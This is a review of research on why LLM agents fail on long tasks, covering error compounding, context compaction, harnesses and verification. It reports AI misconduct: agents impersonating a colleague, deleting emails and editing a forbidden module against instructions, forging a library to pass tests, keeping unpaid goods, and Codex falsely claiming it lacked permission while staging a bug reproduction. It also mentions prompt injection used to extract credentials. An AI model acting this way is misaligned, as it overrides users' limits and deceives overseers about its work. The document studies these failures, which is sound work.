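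It is less clear how often one error leads to more in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that this pattern fitted about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These shares depend on their judgment of each case, because it is often hard to tell whether a single step in such a task was correct.

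*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula (1 − e)^n on nine models over 10,664 runs. In three of the four kinds of task, the agent followed a sequence of instructions to update account balances, track a variable through distractions, or edit a string of characters. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool, and each call revealed only the next link. Geometric decay, which the formula predicts, fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

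The hidden chain produced the steepest falls. The table shows the four models that did best at four steps. The other five models tested were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
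| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

These drops are too steep for a constant error rate. Qwen2.5-72B finished eight steps 87% of the time, so at a constant rate it should have finished 16 steps 76% of the time, but it managed 13%. Every figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts per cell, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Mittal also found that accuracy fell during long runs, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last. These results look more like an error rate that rises during a run than the geometric decay he presents as a law.

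Mittal reports an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. A single agent with a 0.61 chance of completing each step would succeed only 2% of the time at eight steps. The projections make more sense as an average over many combinations of model and task, some of which almost always succeed while others almost always fail. The same mixing of easy and hard tasks complicates METR's curve.

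Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found sudden drops in success across a wider range of work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, takes tasks from four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and lengthens them by inserting steps that the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs and plotted results for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks in the website tasks and after more in the operating-system and database tasks. In the simulated-robot tasks, even a small extension made success much less likely.

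With a constant error rate, each added step lowers the chance of success by fewer percentage points than the one before, so the success rate falls fastest at the beginning. A slow decline followed by a collapse suggests either that errors become more likely as the run goes on or that the longer tasks include something the agent can't do. HORIZON's results can't show which is the case, because its longer tasks add subtasks that may also be harder. An AI judge attributed a large share of the failures to bad planning, especially to breaking a task into the wrong parts. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the judge's labels against a person's on 40 runs.

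### Whether better models escape the arithmetic

Some researchers think compounding is built into language models. Sinha and colleagues trace the assumptions behind the formula to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose slides for a 2023 debate include one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then a long enough answer is almost certain to fail. Mittal similarly regards the eventual collapse of agents as a mathematical certainty, because even though larger models were more reliable per step, none was perfect on any nontrivial task.

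The mathematics is right, but it applies to people as well. According to Ord's reading of METR's data, the professionals who did METR's tasks succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At 12 hours they succeeded more than 20% of the time, compared with the 6% that a half-life would predict. Ord notes that this could mean that people are better at repairing their mistakes, or only that the average combines people of different ability. Either way, people and language models both have a hazard rate above zero, so the important question is how low the rate can go.

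METR's 50% horizon grew twelvefold between February 2025 and February 2026, which in the half-life model means that the hazard rate per hour of human work fell to a twelfth of its earlier level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons up to early 2025 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Sinha and colleagues say that their results describe current models and aren't inherent to transformers, the type of neural network that nearly all of these models use. Their experiment supports this, since Qwen3 models stopped repeating their errors once they reasoned before answering.

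Differences between models tested at the same time support the same conclusion. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models over 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the short tasks. The formula gives 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22%. By contrast, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks. However, a version of DeepSeek-V3 finished only 27% of Mittal's 16-step chains, so the length at which a model's success rate drops sharply depends heavily on the task.

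Agents are still poor at noticing mistakes that produce no error message, and this is the best evidence that the buildup of errors is a lasting problem. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents on jobs that required operating several ordinary computer programs through the screen. Wrong decisions typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the last step. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered without help from only 21.7% to 23.7% of their failures, and never from a planning error. The success rate from a clean start rose from 5% for OpenCUA-72B, an open model, to 85% for GPT 5.5, but the share of errors that a model noticed unprompted rose by only 17.5 percentage points, to at most 37.7%.

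An agent that repaired 23% of its errors would get 1.3 times as far as one that repaired none, while one that repaired 90% would get ten times as far. The true repair rate is probably higher than 23%, because this test started from failures and so left out errors the agent had already repaired.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent's loop did not force it to check whether the message had reached the right person.

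Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together. The fatal mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, something flagged a problem, but the response never fixed it. The sample included only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents repair their mistakes in general.

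Agents do much better when a mistake has a visible consequence. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, every agent that began to starve eventually found food and ate, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, though often after many attempts. When nothing in the game reminded them, the same agents left out details from instructions they had read early on. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents don't make more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, but fail because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake. The paper bases its finding about recovery on small samples and presents it only as directional. Its claim that agents don't make more mistakes on long tasks conflicts with the rising error rates that Mittal and Sinha and colleagues measured, perhaps because their models were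 older or weren't reasoning before they answered.

The evidence suggests that errors compound less as models improve, though most of the clear progress so far is in making fewer errors and repairing visible ones. Weak recovery alone doesn't cap the length of a run, since an agent that still repairs a quarter of its errors but makes a tenth as many will get ten times as far. There would be a cap if some wrong decisions didn't become rarer with better models. Neither HORIZON nor Mittal's study could show whether such errors exist, because neither included the leading models of 2026. When a wrong decision produces no error message, an external check can reveal it before later steps depend on it.

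## What agents forget and lose track of

Some of an agent's wrong decisions in a long run involve information it had earlier but no longer uses. A programmer's first message may still be in the context window but have little influence on what the model does 200 steps later, or the harness may have removed the message to make room. Newer models and harnesses have reduced the damage to benchmark scores, but agents still often lose instructions about what they must not do.

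### When the window fills up

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that a single run on a long programming or machine-learning benchmark produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. Many models can't take in that much at once, although some leading ones have context windows of about a million tokens. Models also use long text unevenly. *MIRAGE* (2026) cites tests in which models often missed facts in the middle of a long text and often used text well only up to a length far below the advertised window.

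In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents on live websites could still use what they had learned earlier after a long stretch of unrelated material. They split each task in two, so that the agent could understand the second half only by using what it had learned in the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport, then have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the halves, they inserted records of unrelated tasks, 25,000 to 150,000 tokens in total. Agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time without these records, but less than 10% of the time in the worst cases with them. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, while that of o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

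Many agents got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. Others carried on with the last unrelated task, for example looking for restaurants on Yelp when the user wanted a map of an amusement park. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of its runs. Chung and colleagues also left the browser open on the last unrelated page, which made the test harder than a long history alone would. All four models they tested date from 2025. The drop was smaller for o4-mini, which suggests that written reasoning prevents part of the loss.

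Agents with long records also repeat work and stop too early. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), 42.6% of a Kimi model's tool calls on a set of web research questions repeated earlier ones. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find every product in a catalogue meeting certain criteria. The agent fetched the first page of 100 products, found no match and concluded that the whole catalogue had none.

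*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After about 12 turns, the agents increasingly reopened files they had already read and repeated tool calls that had already failed, which lowered their efficiency scores by a few percent. Their scores for understanding the code stayed between 0.71 and 0.75, whether the project contained 10,000 tokens or a million. The agents usually started with only a readme and a list of file names and opened what they needed. This suggests that an agent that can search files often doesn't need a very long record, but it doesn't show that the models could use a million tokens of context.

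Longer runs have more steps and longer records, and Mittal tried to separate the effects of the two. He gave models the same sequences of up to 32 operations in three ways: one instruction per turn with the full record, one per turn with a shortened record, and all the instructions in a single message. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full record, 50% with the shortened one and 33% with the single message. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps lowers the odds of success, not the length of the text.

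His result is a good reason not to cut the record just to save money. It is weaker evidence that length is harmless, because shortening the record also removed some of the agent's earlier working. The 32 short operations also fill only a small part of a modern context window, so the experiment can't show what happens after 150,000 tokens.

### How a constraint disappears

When the session record reaches a set size, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, most harnesses compact it. The harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then it deletes the record and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model never sees the discarded information again in that session.

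Suppose the programmer who wanted to move an invoicing program to a new payment service had first told the agent, "Don't touch the refunds module until I've spoken to accounting." The agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens.

1. At step 150, the record reaches 180,000 tokens and the harness compacts it. The model writes a summary of about 2,000 tokens that lists the converted files, a failing test and the next steps. One line reads "Refunds module: leave for now."
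2. At step 320, the record is full again. It contains the first summary and 170 further steps, none of which involve refunds. The programmer's sentence is gone, so the model has only "leave for now" to work from. In the second summary, it lists the refunds module under "not yet converted".
3. At step 330, the agent converts the refunds module. All the tests pass.

The prohibition has become an item on a to-do list, and nothing in the agent's record shows that it did anything wrong.

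Salle and colleagues measured this kind of loss on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. To prevent cheating, the instructions forbid agents to copy the original, use the internet, or build the new program around the old one. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the harness had asked the model to keep the user's constraints.

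Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. On average, about 36% of the rules survived ten compactions. Fewer than 3% would have survived if every compaction had removed 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did. The differences between models probably explain why the loss was slower than that.

Real users' instructions fared better overall. In 44 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue. An agent needs to know which feature comes next, but it can continue without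 knowing that a module is off limits.

Benchmark scores mostly don't reflect what agents forget. Salle and colleagues had the harness compact the record at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came later. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the agent's work is on disk, so it can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files. It usually can't recover a user's remark from the middle of a session this way, because the remark isn't in any file.

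### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* that compaction can cause it, using an experiment modelled on the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and an automatic message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on.

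The agent deleted nothing before the compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In one case the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent followed a goal the user had never set.

Agents also broke instructions they still had. When the user's first message after the compaction repeated the instruction, the inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. Some agents in the ProgramBench experiment started breaking the rules before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context window. Better memory would therefore prevent some goal drift but not all. The inbox agent's goal changed all at once, while the ProgramBench rules disappeared over many compactions. In both cases, someone checking only whether the agent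 was still working would not have noticed the change.

The 30% figure probably overstates the risk with a leading model, since gpt-oss-120b is much weaker than Opus 4.6, which kept most of its rules. A broader test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in which summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average, probably overstates the risk too. They used mostly small open models and inserted the constraints into long records of unrelated work, whereas the constraints that Salle and colleagues studied came from the users' own projects.

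More constraints survived compaction when the record was shorter. In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90% survived when the record was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer survived at 100,000. But a harness that compacts earlier must compact more often, and each compaction can lose information.

### Other ways to keep information

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a simple way to preserve constraints. A small model read only the user's messages and copied the constraints into a separate list, which the harness added to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the main model then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. This method can still miss a constraint that the agent finds in a file or a tool's output, because the small model doesn't read those.

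Many harnesses also have the agent keep notes in files, which survive any number of compactions. The agent loses whatever it doesn't write down, and a note helps only if the agent opens it. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the whole record to a file before each compaction and told the model where to find it. No model did better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One likely reason the file didn't help is that a model won't search for an instruction if the summary contains no sign that it exists.

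A retrieval system does some of the agent's searching. The harness cuts old text into pieces and stores them. When the agent sends a query, the system returns the few pieces that match it best. The store can grow far beyond any context window, but the best matches aren't always the pieces the agent needs. For example, a search for how the refunds module formats dates may not return an earlier message about waiting for accounting.

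Chen and colleagues describe two further weaknesses of retrieval. It becomes less reliable as unrelated sessions build up, long before the store is full. It also works poorly when facts change. If a company switches its rounding rule in March, the store contains both rules, and the agent may retrieve the old one. On a benchmark that tested memory for information revised in later messages, seven systems averaged only 27.9% correct.

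Another approach keeps most of the text out of the main record from the start. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes context folding, in which an agent starts a separate branch for a subtask and reduces it to a short summary when the subtask is done. Some harnesses give the subtask to a new agent with an empty record. That agent might take 80 steps to find out why a test fails, but the main record grows by only a paragraph.

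*AgentFold* (2025) describes an agent that condenses its own record as it works. In one run, it recognised at step 17 that the approach it had tried in steps 6 to 16 didn't work, and replaced the record of those steps with a short note of the failure. Its context mostly stayed below 20,000 tokens.

Folding hides how the agent reached a result. If a fresh agent assumes the wrong rounding rule and reports that the conversion is finished, the main agent has no record of the assumption. The fresh agent also knows only the constraints that the main agent passes on, so an instruction can be lost before any compaction.

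Training can improve what an agent keeps in its record. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* trained a separate model to edit the agent's record. This model wasn't told what to write, but it often kept a short running list of the task's requirements, the current leads, the candidates it had ruled out and the searches that had failed. With this model's help, the Kimi agent hit its step limit much less often. So at least some of the repetition in long runs comes from poor record-keeping, which developers can fix without changing the agent's own model.

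### A year in the vending business

The best-known test of whether agents stay on course over very long runs is *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs. A model had to run a simulated vending machine business, which meant ordering stock by email, filling the machine, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run used more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits in any model's context window.

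Every model had some runs that went wrong. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent couldn't get its goods into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then sent a notice that the business was closing "due to complete system failure". When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

Breakdowns like this showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so lack of space was probably not the main cause. They look more like what Sinha and colleagues found in their addition experiment, where earlier mistakes in the record made later ones more likely.

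Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The model can keep notes and set reminders. It produces 60 to 100 million tokens over the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run. The table shows some of the highest scores, including three from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

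| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. This is strong evidence that length alone no longer makes leading agents break down, at least when they can take notes and the goal stays the same. But they are still far from running the business well. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, four times the best score so far.

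Differences between the top models probably reflect business skill more than memory. Andon Labs found that the best ones also get good prices, by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers. Some of the profit comes from dishonesty, as when GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article about a post by Andon Labs. The agent wrote that it recalled details of the simulation from the benchmark's paper, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and negotiated poorly. A low score like this one doesn't show that the agent forgot anything.

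### Why agents don't learn on the job

An agent that has moved one invoicing program to a new payment service won't move the next one faster unless it gets notes from the first job, whereas an employee usually will. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and running the model doesn't change them. Everything the agent finds out during a run exists only as text in its record or its files. Notes can pass on a supplier's prices or the location of a file, but they are less good at passing on the kind of skill that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words.

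Continual learning means updating a model from its own experience after its main training has ended. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to July 2026, describe several partial versions. A system called SEAM leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on, using logs of successful runs, to produce advice for each new task. Another design keeps skills in an external library and gradually trains the most used ones into the model. MemPO uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose what to keep and what to summarise during a run. This improves the model's handling of memory but doesn't add any knowledge of a particular workplace.

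These systems show that an agent can store some experience in trained weights, but not that it can get steadily better at a job over months, as a person would. According to Chen and colleagues, the least developed part of planning research is planning skill that carries over between tasks. Most work on memory has gone into storage instead. The survey counts 294 papers on external stores and 103 on managing the context window, and has no separate count for memory in the weights.

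One practical reason for this preference is that a user can correct a wrong note in seconds, while correcting a wrong lesson in the weights takes more training. It is also hard to find out what the model has learned. Another reason is that learning from successful runs depends on knowing which runs succeeded. In the invoicing example, the tests passed even though the agent had converted the forbidden refunds module, so a system that trained on the agent's logs would have counted that run as a success.

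## Tools, checks and recovery: the software around the model

The invoicing agent's tests passed because none covered the programmer's instruction about refunds. Tests are one part of the harness, which also includes a task list, tools, an isolated place to run code, saved states, and rules for restarting and stopping. With these parts, engineers can keep agents running for weeks. They have had much less success getting agents to notice mistakes, except where a program can compare the result with a known correct answer.

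### Anthropic's design for long runs

According to Osmani, Anthropic has been the most open of the AI companies about this kind of engineering. Fode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarises the failures Anthropic saw in early long runs. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half finished. In later sessions, agents saw that much of the work existed and declared the whole project complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them. To address these failures, Anthropic first had one agent turn the project description into a task list and another work through it one feature at a time, leaving notes for the next session.

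For a later version, built around Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic divided the work among three agents:

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. It leaves out most technical detail, because a wrong detail at this stage would spread to everything that follows.
2. A generator, which writes the code, picks one feature and proposes what to build and how to test it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. For one feature, a level editor for video games, they agreed on 27 tests.
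3. The generator builds the feature.
4. The evaluator opens the program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and scores it. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a list of faults and tries again.

An Anthropic engineer asked both this harness and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked fine, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the extra computing. It also covers only one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results.

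### What each part prevents and how it fails

A task list keeps an agent from attempting everything at once, and the unfinished items show that the job isn't over. But the list only helps if its items are well chosen. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how the software company Cursor told its agents to implement web standards, and they spent their time on obscure, rarely used features. Cursor also tried setting the whole plan in advance, but some agents went in unhelpful directions and couldn't correct course until the next round of planning.

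Tools let an agent see the effects of its actions. When Anthropic's three agents built a music program, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could do little to judge the music. Tools can also waste an agent's time. Carlini found in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests. He added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of them, and kept the printed results to a few lines so they wouldn't fill the context window.

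The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that also kept passwords and access keys for other systems in the sandbox. An attacker could get the model to reveal these credentials by hiding instructions in text the agent would read, so Anthropic moved the credentials outside the sandbox.

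A closed sandbox causes problems of its own. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) blocked internet access in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* to stop coding agents from looking up the answers. Some agents that couldn't download a software library forged one. Their work passed the tests inside the sandbox but failed in a clean copy without the forgery.

Saved states protect a run against crashes. Anthropic's early design kept the agent's loop, record and sandbox in one place, so one crash lost everything. The newer design stores the record separately. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the record and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the model gets an error message and can request a new one. Restarting doesn't remove mistakes, though, because the saved state contains them too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that giving an agent a fresh start on faulty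 code didn't help unless it was also told that the code was wrong.

Automatic checks are programs, such as tests, that decide without a person whether work is correct. Carlini says they must be nearly perfect, because otherwise an agent will solve the wrong problem. Late in his project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a system that tested each change and enforced the results more strictly. Checks can also be too strict. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one typo could hold up the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin instead let small errors through and reports that their number stayed low and steady, although the code needed a final clean-up before release.

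A second model can review things no test covers, but it may be as lenient as the model that did the work. Anthropic's evaluator would find a real fault, then generate reasons to approve the work anyway. An engineer spent several rounds comparing its verdicts with his own and rewriting its instructions, but the evaluator still missed faults in parts of the program it hadn't explored thoroughly.

A stopping rule has to keep an agent from stopping too early and from continuing without progress. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks each in three harnesses, OpenHands, Goose and OpenCode. In OpenHands, 14 of 100 runs ended with a plausible but wrong solution, while none did in the other two. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, and OpenCode spent more turns doing nothing. Both models showed the same pattern, so how a run ends depends partly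 on the harness. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical successful run with the same model and harness. This is a reason to limit how long an agent may keep trying.

### Runs that lasted for days or weeks

Three of the best-documented long runs in software differ greatly in scale:

| Project | Run time | Agents | Cost | Human input | State of the result |
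| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music program (Anthropic) | about 4 hours | 3 | $124 | one-sentence request | main functions work; far from professional software |
| C compiler (Carlini) | 2 weeks | 16 | just under $20,000 | tests, harness and a way to locate faults | compiles many large programs; its output runs slowly |
| Web browser (Lin) | about 1 week | several hundred at once | trillions of tokens | instructions and harness, revised between runs | partly works |

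Carlini's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the code it produces is too large for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so GCC, an established compiler, compiles that stage instead. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining defects but mostly failed, because new features and repairs often broke something else.

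The two weeks were divided into nearly 2,000 sessions, so if all 16 agents worked throughout, the average session lasted less than three hours. In each session, an agent started with an empty record, read the progress notes, claimed a task by creating a small file, and added its work to the shared code. The run is therefore better evidence that agents can hand work from one session to the next than that a single agent can work for a long time.

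*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes Cursor's first attempts, in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents achieved as much as two or three would have, because most were waiting for access to the file. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Lin then divided them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which each complete one task without information about the rest.

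This system wrote more than a million lines of browser code in about a week, and nobody intervened once the run had started, but people had done a lot of work beforehand. An earlier version of the browser had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which Cursor rewrote for later runs. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". Its engineer told Willison in an interview that he had never meant it for real use. Another Cursor run, which moved the company's own product from one programming framework to another, took more than three weeks. The result passed the automatic tests but still needed careful review.

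*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes one of the longest documented operations of late 2026. A small computer starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of Holloran's software projects. The sessions sort bug reports, repair failing tests and build features that he requested the night before. Holloran reviews the proposed changes and decides which to accept, and the next session starts from the updated code. The schedule has been running for five months, but this is little evidence of how long the agents could have gone on without his reviews.

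### Work with a known right answer

Game decompilation, which means rebuilding a game's source code from the finished program, shows why some work suits very long runs. An agent can take one function (a small piece of the program), write source code for it, compile that code with the original compiler, and compare the result with the original byte by byte. The comparison shows where the two differ. Once they match, the function is finished, and later work can't make it wrong.

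A check like this lets an agent complete a long run even if many of its attempts fail. Suppose an agent gets a function right on 60% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the game has 10,000 functions. Without a check, the agent would have a 0.004% chance of getting even the first 20 right. With a perfect check, it can retry each function until the bytes match, which takes about 17,000 attempts for the whole game. A longer game takes proportionally more attempts, but the agent is no less likely to finish it. In practice, there will be some functions the agent never gets right, but it can skip those and continue.

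The comparison covers only what the program does. A finished game usually lacks the original names and comments, so the agent's code can match every byte and still be hard for a person to read. A check also doesn't give an agent skills it lacks. Carlini's agents could see that their start-up code for Linux was over 60 kilobytes when the limit was 32, but they couldn't make it smaller.

Carlini used GCC, an existing compiler, as a reference to locate faults in the new compiler his 16 agents were building. The agents had easily divided up a large suite of separate tests, but compiling Linux was a single task, so they all found the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If Linux worked, the fault wasn't in the new compiler's share. If it didn't, the agents could move more of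 those files to GCC until they found the one the new compiler had compiled incorrectly. Each agent could then work on a different fault.

Proof checkers give mathematicians a similar advantage. Most paid work has no original to compare with, so somebody has to write the tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recommends using programs to generate large numbers of random tests. He spent ten years at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines created and ran such tests day and night. They served about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, who by default didn't review each other's code. Luu says this produced better quality than any review-based process he has seen. That is one engineer's experience, though several people who tried the method on their own software found bugs immediately. Random tests can reveal a crash without a rule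 for what counts as right, but they need one to reveal a wrong result.

### False reports of success

Luu also describes a case in which an agent's evidence was misleading. He asked Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. It named several changes that couldn't be responsible, then a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a different set-up, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce the failure. The next change it named was the right one, and Luu says the agent still saved him a lot of time.

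Cuadron and Gupta, two researchers at Amazon, measured a milder version of the problem. They took 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of real software projects and gave them to ten agents as requests. The agent handled each request in a new session, working on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but the agent did not see the results.

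On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when they got them one at a time. After all 20 requests, the code passed every test in only 51% of attempts, and 39% of attempts were free of faults throughout. A constant failure rate of 4.6% per request would produce the 39%, so multiplying the success rates of the individual requests fits this result well. When the agents submitted wrong work, it was typically because their own tests had passed. The next request failed about twice as often as it would have on correct code, and later work fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

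Asking another model to review the work barely helped. Cuadron and Gupta showed ten models pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same request, and the models judged 53% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's good experience with its evaluator. But Anthropic's evaluator used specific tests agreed before the work began, and an engineer had corrected its judgement over several rounds. Anthropic also described the faults its evaluator caught without counting those it missed. A reviewer that accepts most wrong work can still produce a useful list of faults, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is correct.

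Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, suspects that many people who report successful runs of hours or days haven't noticed the failures. He checks such claims with mutation testing, which puts deliberate faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. He says the results usually show a high chance that the program is broken without its owner knowing. His cases aren't a systematic sample, but Cuadron and Gupta's results support him, since about half of their runs ended with faulty code that the agents had reported as finished.

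An outside signal helps even when it contains very little information. In a further test, after a faulty request each agent got the message "verification failed" and one chance to repair it. The share of sequences that ended with working code rose from 51% to 59% on average, though the gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. The repairs also broke other things, so more runs had a previously passing test fail at some point.

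More specific messages worked better. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its faults after a single message that named the failing tests, compared with 17% after one bare message and 29% after four.

### How much the engineering matters

Switching from one general-purpose harness to another usually makes little difference to success. When METR moved its time-horizon tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 went from 116 to 119 minutes on the new tasks. On the older tasks, o3 did somewhat better with Vivaria. The comparison shows that the measurements are fairly stable, but neither system has elaborate planning or review, so a more ambitious harness might still improve results.

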